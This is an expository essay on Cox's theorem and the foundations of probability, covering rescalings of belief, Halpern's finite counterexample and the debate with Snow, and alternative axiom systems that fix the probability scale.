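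Quite different premises lead to a similar result. Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, assigns a number, possibly a complex one, to every statement in a finite system. Two of the five principles are that the values of all the other statements determine the value of each statement, and that the rule for doing so depends only on the logical structure. Surace proves that any such assignment has a reparametrisation that is additive over mutually exclusive statements, though the original assignment need not be. The additive version is unique only up to changes that preserve addition, such as multiplying every value by a constant.

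### Only one rescaling gives a probability

If the values of Bel are dense, the premises determine which probability function it can be rescaled to, even though they do not make Bel itself a probability function. To prove this, suppose g₁ and g₂ both rescale Bel to probability functions that obey the product rule. Let h = g₂ ∘ g₁⁻¹, which converts the first set of probabilities into the second. Then h is continuous and strictly increasing, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

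Since both sets of values obey the product rule and the rule for negation,

h(xy) = h(x)h(y) and h(1 − x) = 1 − h(x).

At first these equations hold only for numbers that occur as probabilities of the person's propositions. Density and continuity extend them to all numbers between 0 and 1.

Setting x = 1/2 in the second equation gives h(1/2) = 1 − h(1/2), so h(1/2) = 1/2. By the first equation, h(1/4) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and in the same way h leaves 1/8, 1/16 and every further power of 1/2 unchanged. It also leaves the roots of 1/2 unchanged. If r is the nth root of 1/2, then h(r)^n = h(r^n) = h(1/2) = 1/2, so h(r) = r. So h leaves every number of the form (1/2)^(j/n) unchanged, where j and n are positive whole numbers. Such numbers come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, and h is continuous, so h(x) = x throughout.

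The two rescalings therefore agree on every value from impossibility to certainty. (Halpern's definition also requires g to be defined on the rest of the real line. It can take any values there that keep it continuous, one-to-one and onto, but no belief has a value in that part of the line.) With only a few propositions, the equations may hold at too few points for the argument to work, and more than one rescaling may be possible.

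Both equations are necessary, because the first alone would allow h(x) = x^k for any positive k. Cox removed this freedom by setting his exponent to 1. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) summarises his result by calling the probability calculus unique "up to a constant exponent". This is accurate for scales on which conjunction is already multiplication and certainty is the highest value. But it understates the freedom the premises leave, because they also allow scales that are not powers of probability. Odds are an example, since heads on a fair coin has odds of 1 and no positive power of 1/2 is 1.

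Because g is unique, an observer could work out a person's probabilities without being told what scale the person uses. Suppose the person believes a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, and gives 1/4 to heads, 1/4 to tails and 1/64 to three heads in a row. Heads and tails are equally credible and exactly one must happen, so g(1/4) is 1/2. By the product rule, g(1/64) is 1/8. If the person also gives 1/64 to rain tomorrow, their probability of rain is 1/8.

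*The Quantitative Rules* concludes that one should regard plausibility as an arbitrary function of p, rather than the reverse, because p is "rigidly fixed by the data". The uniqueness of g supports part of this, because a person's beliefs determine only one p. But those beliefs also determine only one set of odds and one set of squared probabilities, so uniqueness does not show that the person must use p.

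### What survives a change of scale

Caticha calls the original and rescaled numbers equivalent because they rank propositions in the same order. *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* (2014) repeats this and adds that the original numbers served only to provide the ranking. If so, changing the scale loses nothing the numbers were meant to convey. But people also do arithmetic with degrees of belief, and much of that arithmetic depends on the scale, as the die example shows.

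| Claim about the die | Probability | Odds | Squared probability | True on every scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Even" is more credible than "one" | 1/2 against 1/6 | 1 against 1/5 | 1/4 against 1/36 | Yes |
| "Even" is certain, supposing a six | 1 | infinite | 1 | Yes |
| Supposing "three or more" makes no difference to "even" | 1/2 both times | 1 both times | 1/4 both times | Yes |
| Supposing "even" raises belief in "six" | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/5 to 1/2 | 1/36 to 1/9 | Yes |
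| "Even" and "five" add up to "even or five" | 2/3 and 2/3 | 6/5 and 2 | 5/18 and 4/9 | No |
| Supposing "even" doubles the value of "six" | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times | No |
| "One" to "one or two" is as big a step as "even" to "three or more" | 1/6 and 1/6 | 3/10 and 1 | 1/12 and 7/36 | No |

The third row is an example of independence. Cox calls one proposition irrelevant to another if supposing the first leaves the value of the second unchanged. This is an equality between two values, so it holds on every scale or on none. The usual formula for independence, which multiplies the two unconditional values, does not hold on every scale. Two independent tosses of a fair coin each have odds of 1 for heads, so the formula would give odds of 1 for two heads, but the correct odds are 1/3.

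Much can be inferred from comparisons alone. Cox imagines someone saying that a politician has at least three rivals who are more likely to be nominated, and that even if nominated he has no better than an even chance of election. On the probability scale, his chance of nomination must be below 1/4, since only one candidate can be nominated. His chance of being nominated and elected is therefore below 1/8. On the scale of squares the limit is 1/64, and in odds it is 1/7. All three limits mean that his election is less credible than three heads in a row.

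One can restate even "twice as probable" so that it holds on every scale. "One or two" is twice as probable as "one" because it combines two incompatible propositions that are each as credible as "one". This remains true when the values are odds, which are 1/2 for "one or two" and 1/5 for "one".

Comparing the sizes of changes is riskier, because a change of scale can reverse which is larger. Suppose one medical test raises the probability of a diagnosis from 10 to 30 per cent, and another raises the probability of a different diagnosis from 80 to 95 per cent. Both tests raise belief on either scale, but the first rise is larger in probability, at 20 points against 15, and the second is larger in odds. The odds of the first diagnosis go from 1/9 to 3/7, a rise of about 0.3, while the odds of the second go from 4 to 19, a rise of 15.

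Averaging several people's opinions raises the same problem. Suppose two forecasters give a proposition probabilities of 10 and 50 per cent. One could average their numbers on any of the scales and convert the result back to a probability.

| Scale used for averaging | Average on that scale | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 30% |
| Odds | 5/9 | about 36% |
| Squared probability | 0.13 | about 36% |
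| Log-odds | log(1/3) | 25% |

Suppose both forecasters also give a second proposition a probability of 28 per cent, so that every method of averaging gives 28 per cent for it. Averaging probabilities makes the first proposition more likely than the second, while averaging log-odds makes it less likely. A change of scale preserves each forecaster's ordering of the two propositions, but it can reverse their order in the average. Cox's premises do not settle which average to use, because they concern only how one person's beliefs depend on each other. Expected values also depend on the scale unless the formula changes with it, because they are sums of outcomes weighted by how strongly a person believes in them.

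## Finite domains: no rescaling, or more than one

The proof of Cox's theorem needs the associativity equation to hold for all numbers between 0 and 1. But someone whose beliefs concern one die or one horse race uses only a few dozen numbers, so Paris's density assumption does not hold for them. Such a person can meet both of Cox's conditions and still have a belief function that no rescaling turns into a probability. In other cases, many rescalings work and lead to different probabilities.

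### When F is the minimum

In 1990 the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published a belief function on a finite set of outcomes, with F(x, y) = min(x, y) and S(x) = 1 − x. The function is not isomorphic to any probability measure, so Halpern cites it as proof that Cox's two conditions do not guarantee an isomorphism by themselves.

A simple example of this kind is a person who, in a race between three horses, gives 1/2 on every supposition to each proposition that is neither impossible (0) nor certain (1). Negation follows the rule 1 − x, since 1 − 1/2 is 1/2. Conjunction follows the minimum. For example, "horse 1 or 2 wins" has the value 1/2, and "horse 1 wins" has the value 1/2 both on that supposition and without it. No rescaling turns the minimum into multiplication, so these beliefs are not isomorphic to a probability.

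This person also has no consistent rule for "or". "Horse 1" and "horse 2" each have the value 1/2, and so does "horse 1 or 2". "Horse 1 or 2" and "horse 3" also have the value 1/2 each, but one of them is certain to be true. Halpern reports that Dubois and Prade noticed the same defect in their own example.

Cox required F to be twice differentiable, but min is not differentiable where x = y. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, Dubois and Prade object that common sense cannot justify such a technical requirement, and that continuity and strict monotonicity would do instead. For the race, strict monotonicity is the condition that matters. A smooth function can pass through any finite set of points, so some smooth function agrees with min at the few values the person uses. But no strictly increasing function does, because F(1/2, 1/2) and F(1, 1/2)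 must both be 1/2.

The example is a weak objection to Cox's theorem. The person in it finds "horse 1 wins" exactly as credible as "horse 1 or 2 wins" while thinking horse 2 might win, which few people would defend. Dubois and Prade's main complaint is about negation. If belief in not-A depends only on belief in A, a single number has to describe both, and it can't distinguish being possible from being certain.

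### Halpern's twelve points

Halpern's own example, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 1999, is much harder to dismiss. Its F is infinitely differentiable, symmetric, and strictly increasing wherever both arguments are above 0. As with multiplication, F(x, 1) = x and F(x, 0) = 0. S(x) = 1 − x, and the beliefs add over incompatible events.

There are twelve possible outcomes, w₁ to w₁₂, which have weights and fall into four groups of three.

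| Group | First point | Second point | Third point |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| w₄, w₅, w₆ | 5 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁴ |
| w₇, w₈, w₉ | 3 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10⁸ |
| w₁₀, w₁₁, w₁₂ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 14 × 10¹⁸ |

These weights define an ordinary probability function, Pr. Pr(V|U) is the weight of the outcomes in both V and U divided by the weight of U.

Halpern then changes Pr slightly to get a belief function, Bel₀. If a supposition leaves w₁₀, w₁₁ and w₁₂ all possible, he moves a weight of δ × 10¹⁸ from w₁₀ to w₁₁, so that they weigh (3 − δ) × 10¹⁸ and (2 + δ) × 10¹⁸. Otherwise he keeps the original weights. He chooses δ > 0 small enough that whenever one conditional belief is higher than another under Pr, it is also higher under Bel₀. Such a δ exists because Pr takes only finitely many values, so there is a smallest gap between them. No value of Bel₀ differs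 from the corresponding value of Pr by more than δ.

On any single supposition, Bel₀ is a probability function, since moving weight from one point to another does not change the total. The problem arises when we compare suppositions. The next table gives the values of Bel₀ within each group.

| Group | First point, supposing the first or second | First or second point, supposing the group | First point, supposing the group |
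|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| w₄, w₅, w₆ | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| w₇, w₈, w₉ | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| w₁₀, w₁₁, w₁₂ | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F has to turn the first two values into the third. Now let x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, and combine them in both orders:

- F(x, F(y, z)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19, from the rows for w₄ and w₁₀.
- F(F(x, y), z) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, from the rows for w₁ and w₇.

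So F is not associative. Choosing a different F would not help, because the person's beliefs fix all four of the values used here.

Cox's derivation of associativity does not apply to these three numbers. It requires four nested events whose successive values are 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Among the twelve points, one chain contains 3/5 and 5/11, and another contains 5/11 and 11/19, but no chain contains all three.

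It follows that there is no g. If there were one, the product rule would give

g(3/19) = g(3/11) × g(11/19) = g(3/5) × g(5/11) × g(11/19) = g(3/5) × g(5/19) = g((3 − δ)/19),

and g would give the same result for two different numbers. This argument does not assume that g is continuous or increasing, or that the rescaled values add. No one-to-one function at all makes Bel₀ obey the product rule.

### Why a smooth F still exists

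F only has to give the right result for pairs of values that occur in the person's beliefs, and there are finitely many of those. But the same pair might occur twice and need two different results, and then no F would work. This would happen if 3/5 and 5/19 also occurred together in a chain that the shift does not affect, because the result there would be 3/19.

The powers of ten prevent this. When a supposition mixes points from several groups, the heaviest group far outweighs the others, so every conditional value is within 0.002 of one that arises inside a single group. Halpern uses this to check, case by case, that no pair of inputs requires two different outputs. The choice of δ then ensures that higher inputs give higher outputs. A smooth, increasing function can pass through all the required points. It equals xy for every supposition that excludes at least one of w₁₀, w₁₁ and w₁₂,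 and differs very slightly from xy for some of the others.

The example also defeats a proof that starts from additivity. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach assumed that beliefs in incompatible propositions add, which requires

F(x, z) + F(y, z) = F(x + y, z).

If this equation holds for all numbers and F(1, z) = z, then F has to be multiplication. Bel₀ satisfies the equation for the values it actually takes. For example, F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19 and F(2/5, 5/19) is (2 + δ)/19, which add up to 5/19, as the equation requires. But there are too few such cases to force F to be multiplication. Halpern lists several later versions of Cox's theorem, from artificial intelligence research, that fail for the same example.

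Starting from comparisons instead of numbers does not avoid the problem either. In a 1973 book, Terrence Fine gave conditions on judgements of the form "A given B is at least as probable as C given D". He concluded that numbers agreeing with those judgements would have an associative F. Halpern shows that the ordering produced by Bel₀ meets the conditions, except for a restriction on which suppositions are allowed, which can be met by adding a thirteenth point to the domain. Any numbers that agree with this ordering must be equal exactly where the values of Bel₀ are equal, so they too have no associative F. No choice of scale can remove the obstacle, because it lies in how the person ranks their beliefs.

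Still, Bel₀ is within δ of a probability function. Halpern conjectures that every belief function meeting Cox's conditions is close to one that is isomorphic to a probability, though he leaves open what "close" should mean. He also says he is not suggesting that anyone give up probability, which has many other justifications.

### The exchange with Snow

Halpern first presented the example at a conference in 1996, and thought that Cox had overlooked the need for associativity to hold everywhere. Paul Snow (1998) replied in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* that Cox had made the assumption that blocks the counterexample. In *Cox's Theorem*, a message to a mailing list in March 1999, Snow located the assumption on the sixth page of Cox's 1946 paper, just after equation 8. Snow wrote because a colleague had been criticized for relying on a theorem whose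 correctness seemed to be in dispute.

Halpern (1999), in *Re: Cox's Theorem*, was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right. He thought the mistake changed neither his technical results nor their interpretation, since many later authors had not stated the assumption. Cox's 1978 paper did not state it either. Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, explained that Cox no longer needed it by then, because he had come to treat the rules of probability as relations between variables and made clear how dense their possible values were. Snow also complained that later writers had treated Cox as if he had prescribed a single compulsory model of belief. Halpern (1999), in *Re: counterexample to cox*, answered that Cox's own views were irrelevant, and that anyone who uses such an argument has to list its assumptions carefully, which very few people had done.

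Halpern's main reply, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* later that year, was that the assumption makes matters worse, if anything. Cox showed that any associative F with continuous second derivatives is multiplication on some other scale. That is a fact about functions of two variables and has nothing to do with belief. So anyone who assumes that an associative F governs their beliefs has already assumed much of the conclusion.

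Snow was right about what Cox wrote, but Halpern has the stronger argument about whether assuming associativity is reasonable. The case for associativity is that two ways of working out the same belief along a chain of nested events should agree. Without such a chain, there is only one way to work out the belief, so no disagreement can arise. The assumption is false of someone with the beliefs in Bel₀, so the theorem gives them no reason to change those beliefs.

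### Halpern's repairs

Halpern describes several ways to recover the theorem. One is to state openly the assumption Cox made in 1946, that the equations hold for all numbers between 0 and 1. Assuming this for the associativity equation alone does not seem to be enough, because the proof also needs both equations for negation. Halpern points out that Snow's defence of Cox did not mention the longer of the two. Requiring S(x) = 1 − x from the start, as Cox did in 1978, avoids both negation equations, but Halpern finds the resulting theorem less compelling.

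Another repair is to suppose that the person also has beliefs about a long series of independent tosses of a fair coin. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally credible outcomes, and a set of 614 of these has a probability very close to 3/5. With more tosses, there are chains of nested events with probabilities arbitrarily close to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, or to any other three probabilities. If the person's beliefs about the coins follow these probabilities, the density assumption holds, and since F is continuous, it must be associative. So no single continuous F can fit both the beliefs in Bel₀ and these beliefs about coins.

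The economist and statistician Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in his theory of preference. Halpern objects that this assumption requires people to have beliefs about events they were never interested in, and that those beliefs must still satisfy all of Paris's conditions. The objection seems weak for coins, because most people who have a view about a horse race also have one about a coin. But the same F must also combine people's beliefs whether they concern coins, horses, or both.

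Halpern's remaining repair applies the same Bel, F and S to many domains at once. Each domain can be finite, provided that the chains from all the domains together come close to every triple of numbers. A single g then works for every domain. Halpern calls this perhaps the most reasonable way to recover the theorem. He thinks Jaynes assumed something like it, since Jaynes worked with finite sets and accepted infinite ones only as limits.

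A bag of nineteen numbered tickets is enough to rule out Bel₀ under this repair. Suppose someone draws one ticket and has equal belief in each. For the events "at most 3", "at most 5", "at most 11" and "any number", the belief in each event given the next is 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, the combination that was missing among the twelve points. Since "at most 3" given "at most 5" has the value 3/5, and "at most 5" has the value 5/19, F(3/5, 5/19) must be 3/19 for the tickets, but it must be (3 − δ)/19 for the twelve points. A person with both sets of beliefs therefore cannot use the same F for both.

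It is natural to want a value of 1/2 to mean the same strength of belief about horses as about tickets. The theorem also needs a separate assumption, that the same rule should combine beliefs in both domains.

Nir Friedman, a colleague of Halpern's, conjectured that the theorem holds within one finite domain if all of a person's beliefs have different values, leaving aside impossibility and certainty. This condition would exclude anyone who thinks a die is fair, because they give each face the same value.

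### Van Horn's case for a theory without gaps

Van Horn defends a version of the density assumption that he calls universality. It requires a set of permitted values with at least one in every interval. The set need not include every real number, so someone could use only fractions. For any three permitted values, some state of information must give a proposition A₁ the first value, A₂ supposing A₁ the second, and A₃ supposing both the third. A state of information is everything a person has to go on, including evidence that makes nothing certain.

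Van Horn argues that the theory should extend ordinary propositional logic, which applies to any subject about which people can form propositions. It should therefore be able to handle three unrelated propositions, however plausible each of them is, and a theory with intervals of forbidden values could not. He compares Halpern's concern with single domains to needing new rules of logic for every new topic in mathematics, which would have kept anyone from making much progress.

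He also denies that a finite domain has only finitely many values. Even if the propositions stay the same, a person's information about them can vary continuously. For example, how credible it is that a certain radioactive atom will decay within the next hour depends on the isotope's half-life, which could be any of a continuum of values before anyone measures it. Halpern's notation Bel(A|B) shows the supposition B but not the background information, which makes the range of values look smaller than it is.

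Another of Van Horn's examples is about a point somewhere on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle. The taller and narrower the triangle, the more credible it is that the point lies on the vertical side. Van Horn says this value rises almost to certainty, which cannot be right if equal lengths are equally likely to contain the point. It approaches 1/2, because the sloping side of a very tall triangle is about as long as the vertical one. The example still yields every value from 0 to 1/2, and the proposition that the point is not on the vertical side yields the rest.

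Halpern objected that density rules out belief that comes in only finitely many degrees. Van Horn replies that Halpern does not say why anyone would want belief to be like this. One possible reason is that people cannot feel the difference between a confidence of 0.6 and one of 0.6001. Van Horn quotes Snow's answer that a person can adopt a precise value from a measurement or a physical model without feeling anything so precise.

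This is a good defence if the aim is to choose a general method of reasoning, such as the one Jaynes wanted for his robot. The designer has to specify what the method would do with information that has not yet come in, and a method that followed Bel₀ for the twelve points would need a different F elsewhere. The defence is less effective against a person who has the beliefs in Bel₀ today. Universality concerns what they would believe given other information, which Cox's two conditions do not cover when applied only to their current beliefs. To criticise the person, one would have to add that a rational believer uses the same F in every state of information.

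### More than one probability

The opposite problem arises when there are very few outcomes. Suppose a person thinks only about whether a football match will go ahead, with belief 0.6 that it will and 0.4 that it will not. Given either outcome, belief in that outcome is 1 and belief in the other is 0, so the only values that occur are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.

Now let g be a continuous, increasing function with

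g(0) = 0, g(0.4) = 0.3, g(0.6) = 0.7 and g(1) = 1.

We can let g be linear between these points. The rescaled beliefs, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to 1. They also obey the product rule, which here only involves multiplying by 0 or 1. Bel is therefore isomorphic to a probability function that gives the match a 0.7 chance of going ahead, even though Bel is already a probability function and gives it 0.6. Other choices of g can produce any number between 1/2 and 1, such as 0.51 or 0.99, because g only has to keep the match more likely to go ahead than not.

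Requiring Cox's equations to hold for all numbers does not settle which probability is meant. The rules F(x, y) = xy and S(x) = 1 − x fit the person's beliefs and satisfy the equations. But so do

F'(x, y) = g⁻¹(g(x) × g(y)) and S'(x) = g⁻¹(1 − g(x)),

apart from the longer negation equation, which one has to restate for the new scale. If the person's rules are F and S, the matching probability is 0.6, and if they are F' and S', it is 0.7. The two pairs of rules differ only at numbers that are not the value of any of the person's beliefs.

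A third outcome reduces this freedom a great deal. Suppose the match is under way and the person gives 0.5 to a win for the home team, 0.3 to a draw and 0.2 to a loss. A win is as credible as its negation, so g(0.5) has to be 0.5. The other two values can still move a little, for example to 0.305 and 0.195. The person's beliefs, including conditional ones, take eleven different values between 0 and 1, and this change leaves them in the same order. But the probability of a loss cannot go below about 0.191, because "a loss, supposing no win" would then become less credible than "a draw, supposing no loss", and at present it is more credible. It also cannot go above about 0.207, because "a loss, supposing no draw" would then become more credible than "a draw".

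In a finite domain, equal beliefs can leave no choice of probabilities. If the six faces of a die are equally credible, each must have a probability of 1/6, and this determines every other probability, conditional or not.

Adding coin tosses removes the choice in the football example. Suppose the person finds the match going ahead more credible than ten tosses producing one of 614 chosen sequences, but less credible than the tosses producing one of 615. If all 1,024 sequences are equally credible, the probability of the match going ahead must be between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or roughly 0.5996 and 0.6006, so it can't be 0.7.

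## Theorems that fix the scale by an extra premise

Squared probabilities meet Cox's conditions whenever the probabilities do. So if a theorem implies that belief values add, squared probabilities must violate one of its premises, and that premise sets the scale. In some theorems it is an explicit axiom, while in others it is part of a definition and easier to miss.

### Addition as a premise

Reichenbach (1949), in *The Theory of Probability*, simply took addition as an axiom. As Halpern reconstructs it, his argument has four assumptions:

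1. Belief values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Whatever follows from the supposition has the value 1.
3. The values of incompatible propositions add.
4. There is a conjunction function F, and it is differentiable.

The conclusion is that F is multiplication. Let z be belief in B, and let x and y be beliefs in two incompatible propositions on the supposition of B. One can add x and y before applying F or afterwards, so

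F(x + y, z) = F(x, z) + F(y, z).

Also, F(1, z) = z, since 1 is the value of certainty. Now take x to be 1/3. Three lots of F(1/3, z) add up to F(1, z), which is z, so F(1/3, z) is z/3. The same reasoning gives F(x, z) = xz for every fraction x, and continuity covers the numbers in between. (This needs the equation to hold for numbers that may not be anyone's beliefs, which is how Halpern's twelve-point example escapes.)

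Someone whose degrees of belief are squared probabilities violates the third assumption. The first three assumptions already make Bel a probability function on each supposition, so Reichenbach's proof adds only the product rule.

Reichenbach had a reason to accept addition, because he held that the axioms also follow from interpreting probabilities as frequencies. If 3 per cent of influenza patients die in the first week and 2 per cent in the second, then 5 per cent die within two weeks. But this is a fact about proportions of patients, and someone who knows those proportions could still record their beliefs as the squares of those proportions. So additivity, as a claim about belief, is assumed here rather than derived.

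In 1966, János Aczél assumed less than Reichenbach, who had assumed addition. Aczél assumed only that when A and B are incompatible, a continuous function G, strictly increasing in each argument, gives the belief in "A or B" from the beliefs in A and B. He also assumed that belief takes every value between those for impossibility and certainty. He required F to exist but assumed nothing about its form.

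His proof treats G as Cox's treats F. Grouping three incompatible propositions in two ways shows that G is associative, so G becomes addition after a change of scale. On the new scale, F satisfies Reichenbach's equation and is therefore multiplication. Requiring "or" to be addition fixes the scale up to a constant multiple, and giving certainty the value 1 fixes the multiple, so the spare exponent in Cox's proof does not arise.

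Halpern doubts that Aczél's assumption about the range of values is strong enough. The assumption could mean that every number is the value of some proposition on some supposition, or that every number occurs on every supposition. Neither reading obviously guarantees that G is associative for all the numbers the proof needs. Aczél knew of the problem, and in later work he used a stronger assumption that only infinite domains can satisfy.

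Even with that repaired, the result is another rescaling theorem. For squared probabilities, G(x, y) is (√x + √y)², which is continuous and strictly increasing, so someone who uses squared probabilities satisfies all of Aczél's premises. Aczél has no premise that sets the scale, so his conclusion is weaker than Reichenbach's.

### Estimates that follow a change of unit

Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, reach the usual rules without continuity, density or associativity. They do it by widening the subject from propositions to unknown numbers, such as tomorrow's noon temperature. Each unknown x has a plausible value PV(x|e) on the supposition e, which is roughly a best estimate of x. The axiom they call strong rescaling is

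PV(ax + b|e) = a × PV(x|e) + b,

for any known numbers a and b. If the plausible value of the temperature is 20 degrees Celsius, for example, it has to be 68 degrees Fahrenheit, since converting means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Setting a to 0 shows that a known number is its own plausible value.

Dupré and Tipler define the plausibility of a proposition A as the plausible value of its indicator, the unknown number that is 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false. If A is certain, its indicator is known to be 1, so its plausibility is 1. Likewise, if A is impossible, its plausibility is 0. The indicator of not-A is 1 minus the indicator of A, so the axiom with a = −1 and b = 1 implies that the plausibility of not-A is 1 minus that of A. Cox had to solve a difficult equation to get his negation rule and then choose an exponent, but this derivation requires neither step.

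The product rule needs one more axiom, which is close to Cox's premise about conjunction. It concerns the product of an unknown x and the indicator of B, which equals x if B is true and 0 otherwise. For a given B, the plausible value of this product depends only on the plausible value of x supposing B, so x can be replaced by the known number equal to that value. With the die, let B be "even" and let x be the indicator of "more than three". The plausible value of x supposing B is 2/3, so 2/3 can replace x. The plausible value of 2/3 times the indicator of B is 2/3 times 1/2, or 1/3. Since x times the indicator of B is the indicator of "four or six", the plausibility of "four or six" is 1/3.

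Strong rescaling would not be enough without this second axiom, because medians also follow changes of unit but give quite different results. Suppose one of ten equally likely tickets is drawn. The median of the indicator of "at most 6" is 1, since six of the ten tickets make it true. Given "at most 6", the indicator of "at most 4" also has a median of 1, the same as the known number 1. The second axiom then requires "at most 4" to have the same value as "at most 6", but the median of the indicator of "at most 4" is 0.

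Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, argue for strong rescaling by picturing the plausibility of a statement as a point on a line segment. One end is the plausibility of a statement known to be true, and the other is that of a statement known to be false. On this picture, one should be able to give the plausibility on any scale from a to b, whatever scale one started with.

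This seems right, but a person who uses squares can also do it. They put heads a quarter of the way from "false" to "true", or 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. They run into trouble only when the segment is reversed. Heads is then three quarters of the way along, but they put tails at a quarter too. The requirement that A be as far from "false" as not-A is from "true" rules them out, and this is already the rule S(x) = 1 − x.

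Strong rescaling is a reasonable demand of rationality when applied to estimates of temperature or length. Someone who estimates a rod at one metre and also at fifty inches has made a mistake. But identifying a degree of belief with the estimate of an indicator is a definition. A person could make all the estimates that Dupré and Tipler require, without any conflict between them, and use the square of each indicator's estimate as their belief value. So I would class this identification, which sets the scale, as a measurement convention, although strong rescaling, the axiom it works through, is more than that.

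### Equal cases as a ruler

Other systems measure belief much as a ruler measures length. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) summarises one with five axioms, taken mainly from the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. Three axioms are about comparing options and events consistently. The fourth supplies "standard events", which serve as units, like centimetres or kilograms. The fifth is that every event is exactly as likely as some standard event.

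Suppose the standard events concern one ticket drawn from a bag of 100, numbered 1 to 100 and all equally likely. To measure a person's belief in rain tomorrow, we can offer them a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if the ticket is at most 30. They choose rain. When the limit is 45, they choose the ticket. Trying limits in between shows that they are indifferent at 37, so their belief in rain is 37/100. Suppose that snow without rain matches 12 tickets in the same way. If they are consistent, "rain, or snow without rain" will match 49 tickets, so their belief in it will be 49/100, the sum of the other two.

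Every step before the last only compares events. A person who assigned a set of n tickets the value (n/100)² would accept and refuse exactly the same offers, and would still find rain as likely as drawing one of 37 tickets. But rain would then have the value 0.1369, snow without rain 0.0144, and the two together 0.2401, which is not their sum. Sosa and colleagues list among the results of the axioms that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability measures. That result also depends on setting the value of a standard event to its share of the tickets, which is a measurement convention, like marking a ruler in equal steps.

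The comparisons are hard for people to make. Someone might have no preference for any number of tickets from 31 to 44, without being indifferent at one exact point. The fifth axiom rules this out. Sosa and colleagues compare the axiom to physical measurement, where the theory assumes a continuous scale although readings have limited accuracy. The idea of starting from equal cases predates this system. Good (1950) defined numerical probability by the judgement of equally probable alternatives, before turning to the laws of addition and multiplication.

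Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, do without a separate bag of tickets and count the possibilities themselves. A model of what exists, such as "there is a standard deck of cards", determines a set of indivisible possibilities. The evidence for a proposition, E(A), is the number of possibilities in which it is true. For one unknown card, that is 4 for an ace, 12 for a face card and 36 for a card from two to ten. Probability is then a share of the total:

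P(A) = E(A)/E(A or not-A).

Conditional probability is E(A and B)/E(B), and the product rule follows from cancelling E(B) in a product of two fractions. Fiorillo and colleagues note that this is considerably simpler than the usual justification of Cox's rules. It is simpler because the numbers of possibilities in two separate sets add, so additivity follows from the definition of evidence.

They do call the choice of an absolute scale a convention, and say that any scale will cancel. This is true of multiplication by a constant. If each card counted as two units of evidence, an ace would have 8 units out of 104, which is still 1/13. But squaring doesn't cancel. If evidence were the square of the number of cards, an ace would have 16 units out of 2,704, or 1/169.

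They give two arguments for counting every possibility equally. The first is that all numbers rest on counting the members of a set equally. The second is that reason alone could never justify giving more evidence to one indivisible possibility than to another. This second argument supports equal values for equal cases, but squaring the probabilities keeps those values equal. Each card would have the value 1/2,704, and the four aces together would have 16/2,704 instead of 4/2,704, the sum of their separate values.

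Fiorillo and colleagues also define odds from the same evidence, as E(A)/E(not-A), and remark that odds and log-odds have convenient symmetries that probability lacks. Their axioms do not determine whether probability or odds is the correct number for a belief. They see no useful mathematical distinction between evidence and belief, so for belief they in effect assume additivity and set the total at 1 by convention.

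### Counting cases without fixing a scale

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, also ends up counting cases, but from premises that mention no numbers at all. He drops the functions F and S and the density assumption. He does not assume that degrees of plausibility are real numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared. He writes A|X for the plausibility of A when the proposition X is all the information one has, and sets four requirements:

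1. Logically equivalent information gives the same plausibility, and so do two propositions that are equivalent given the information.
2. Defining a new symbol does not affect the plausibility of propositions that do not mention it.
3. Adding irrelevant information, which shares no symbols with A or X and does not contradict itself, makes no difference to A|X.
4. If X guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

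Each requirement carries over a property of ordinary propositional logic. For example, introducing an abbreviation halfway through a proof does not change what follows from the assumptions.

Suppose all one knows is "a or b". There are three possible cases: both are true, only a is true, or only b is true. The second requirement lets one name these cases t₁, t₂ and t₃. The information is then that exactly one of the three holds, and a is "t₁ or t₂". Since a and b are now only abbreviations, one can drop them. The plausibility of a is therefore the plausibility that one of the first two cases out of three holds, and any other question with two favourable cases out of three reduces to the same question.

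Adding an irrelevant proposition, that exactly one of c and d is true, splits every case in two, so a is true in four cases out of six. By the third requirement, the plausibility of a does not change. The same argument works for a split into any number of parts, so the plausibility depends only on the ratio of favourable cases to all cases.

The fourth requirement puts the ratios in order. For example, 1/2 and 2/3 can be written as three cases out of six and four cases out of six. The first three cases are included in the first four, so 2/3 is the strictly greater plausibility. Any two fractions have a common denominator, so Van Horn can prove that all plausibilities are comparable without assuming it. The requirement also excludes a system with only the values "true", "false" and "unknown", which satisfies the other three requirements.

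Van Horn proves that there is an order isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves order, between plausibilities and the rational numbers from 0 to 1. It matches the plausibility A|X with the number of cases in which A and X are both true, divided by the number in which X is true. This ratio is the classical definition of probability, which Laplace stated for cases that are "equally possible". Van Horn derives it without first assuming that the cases are equally possible.

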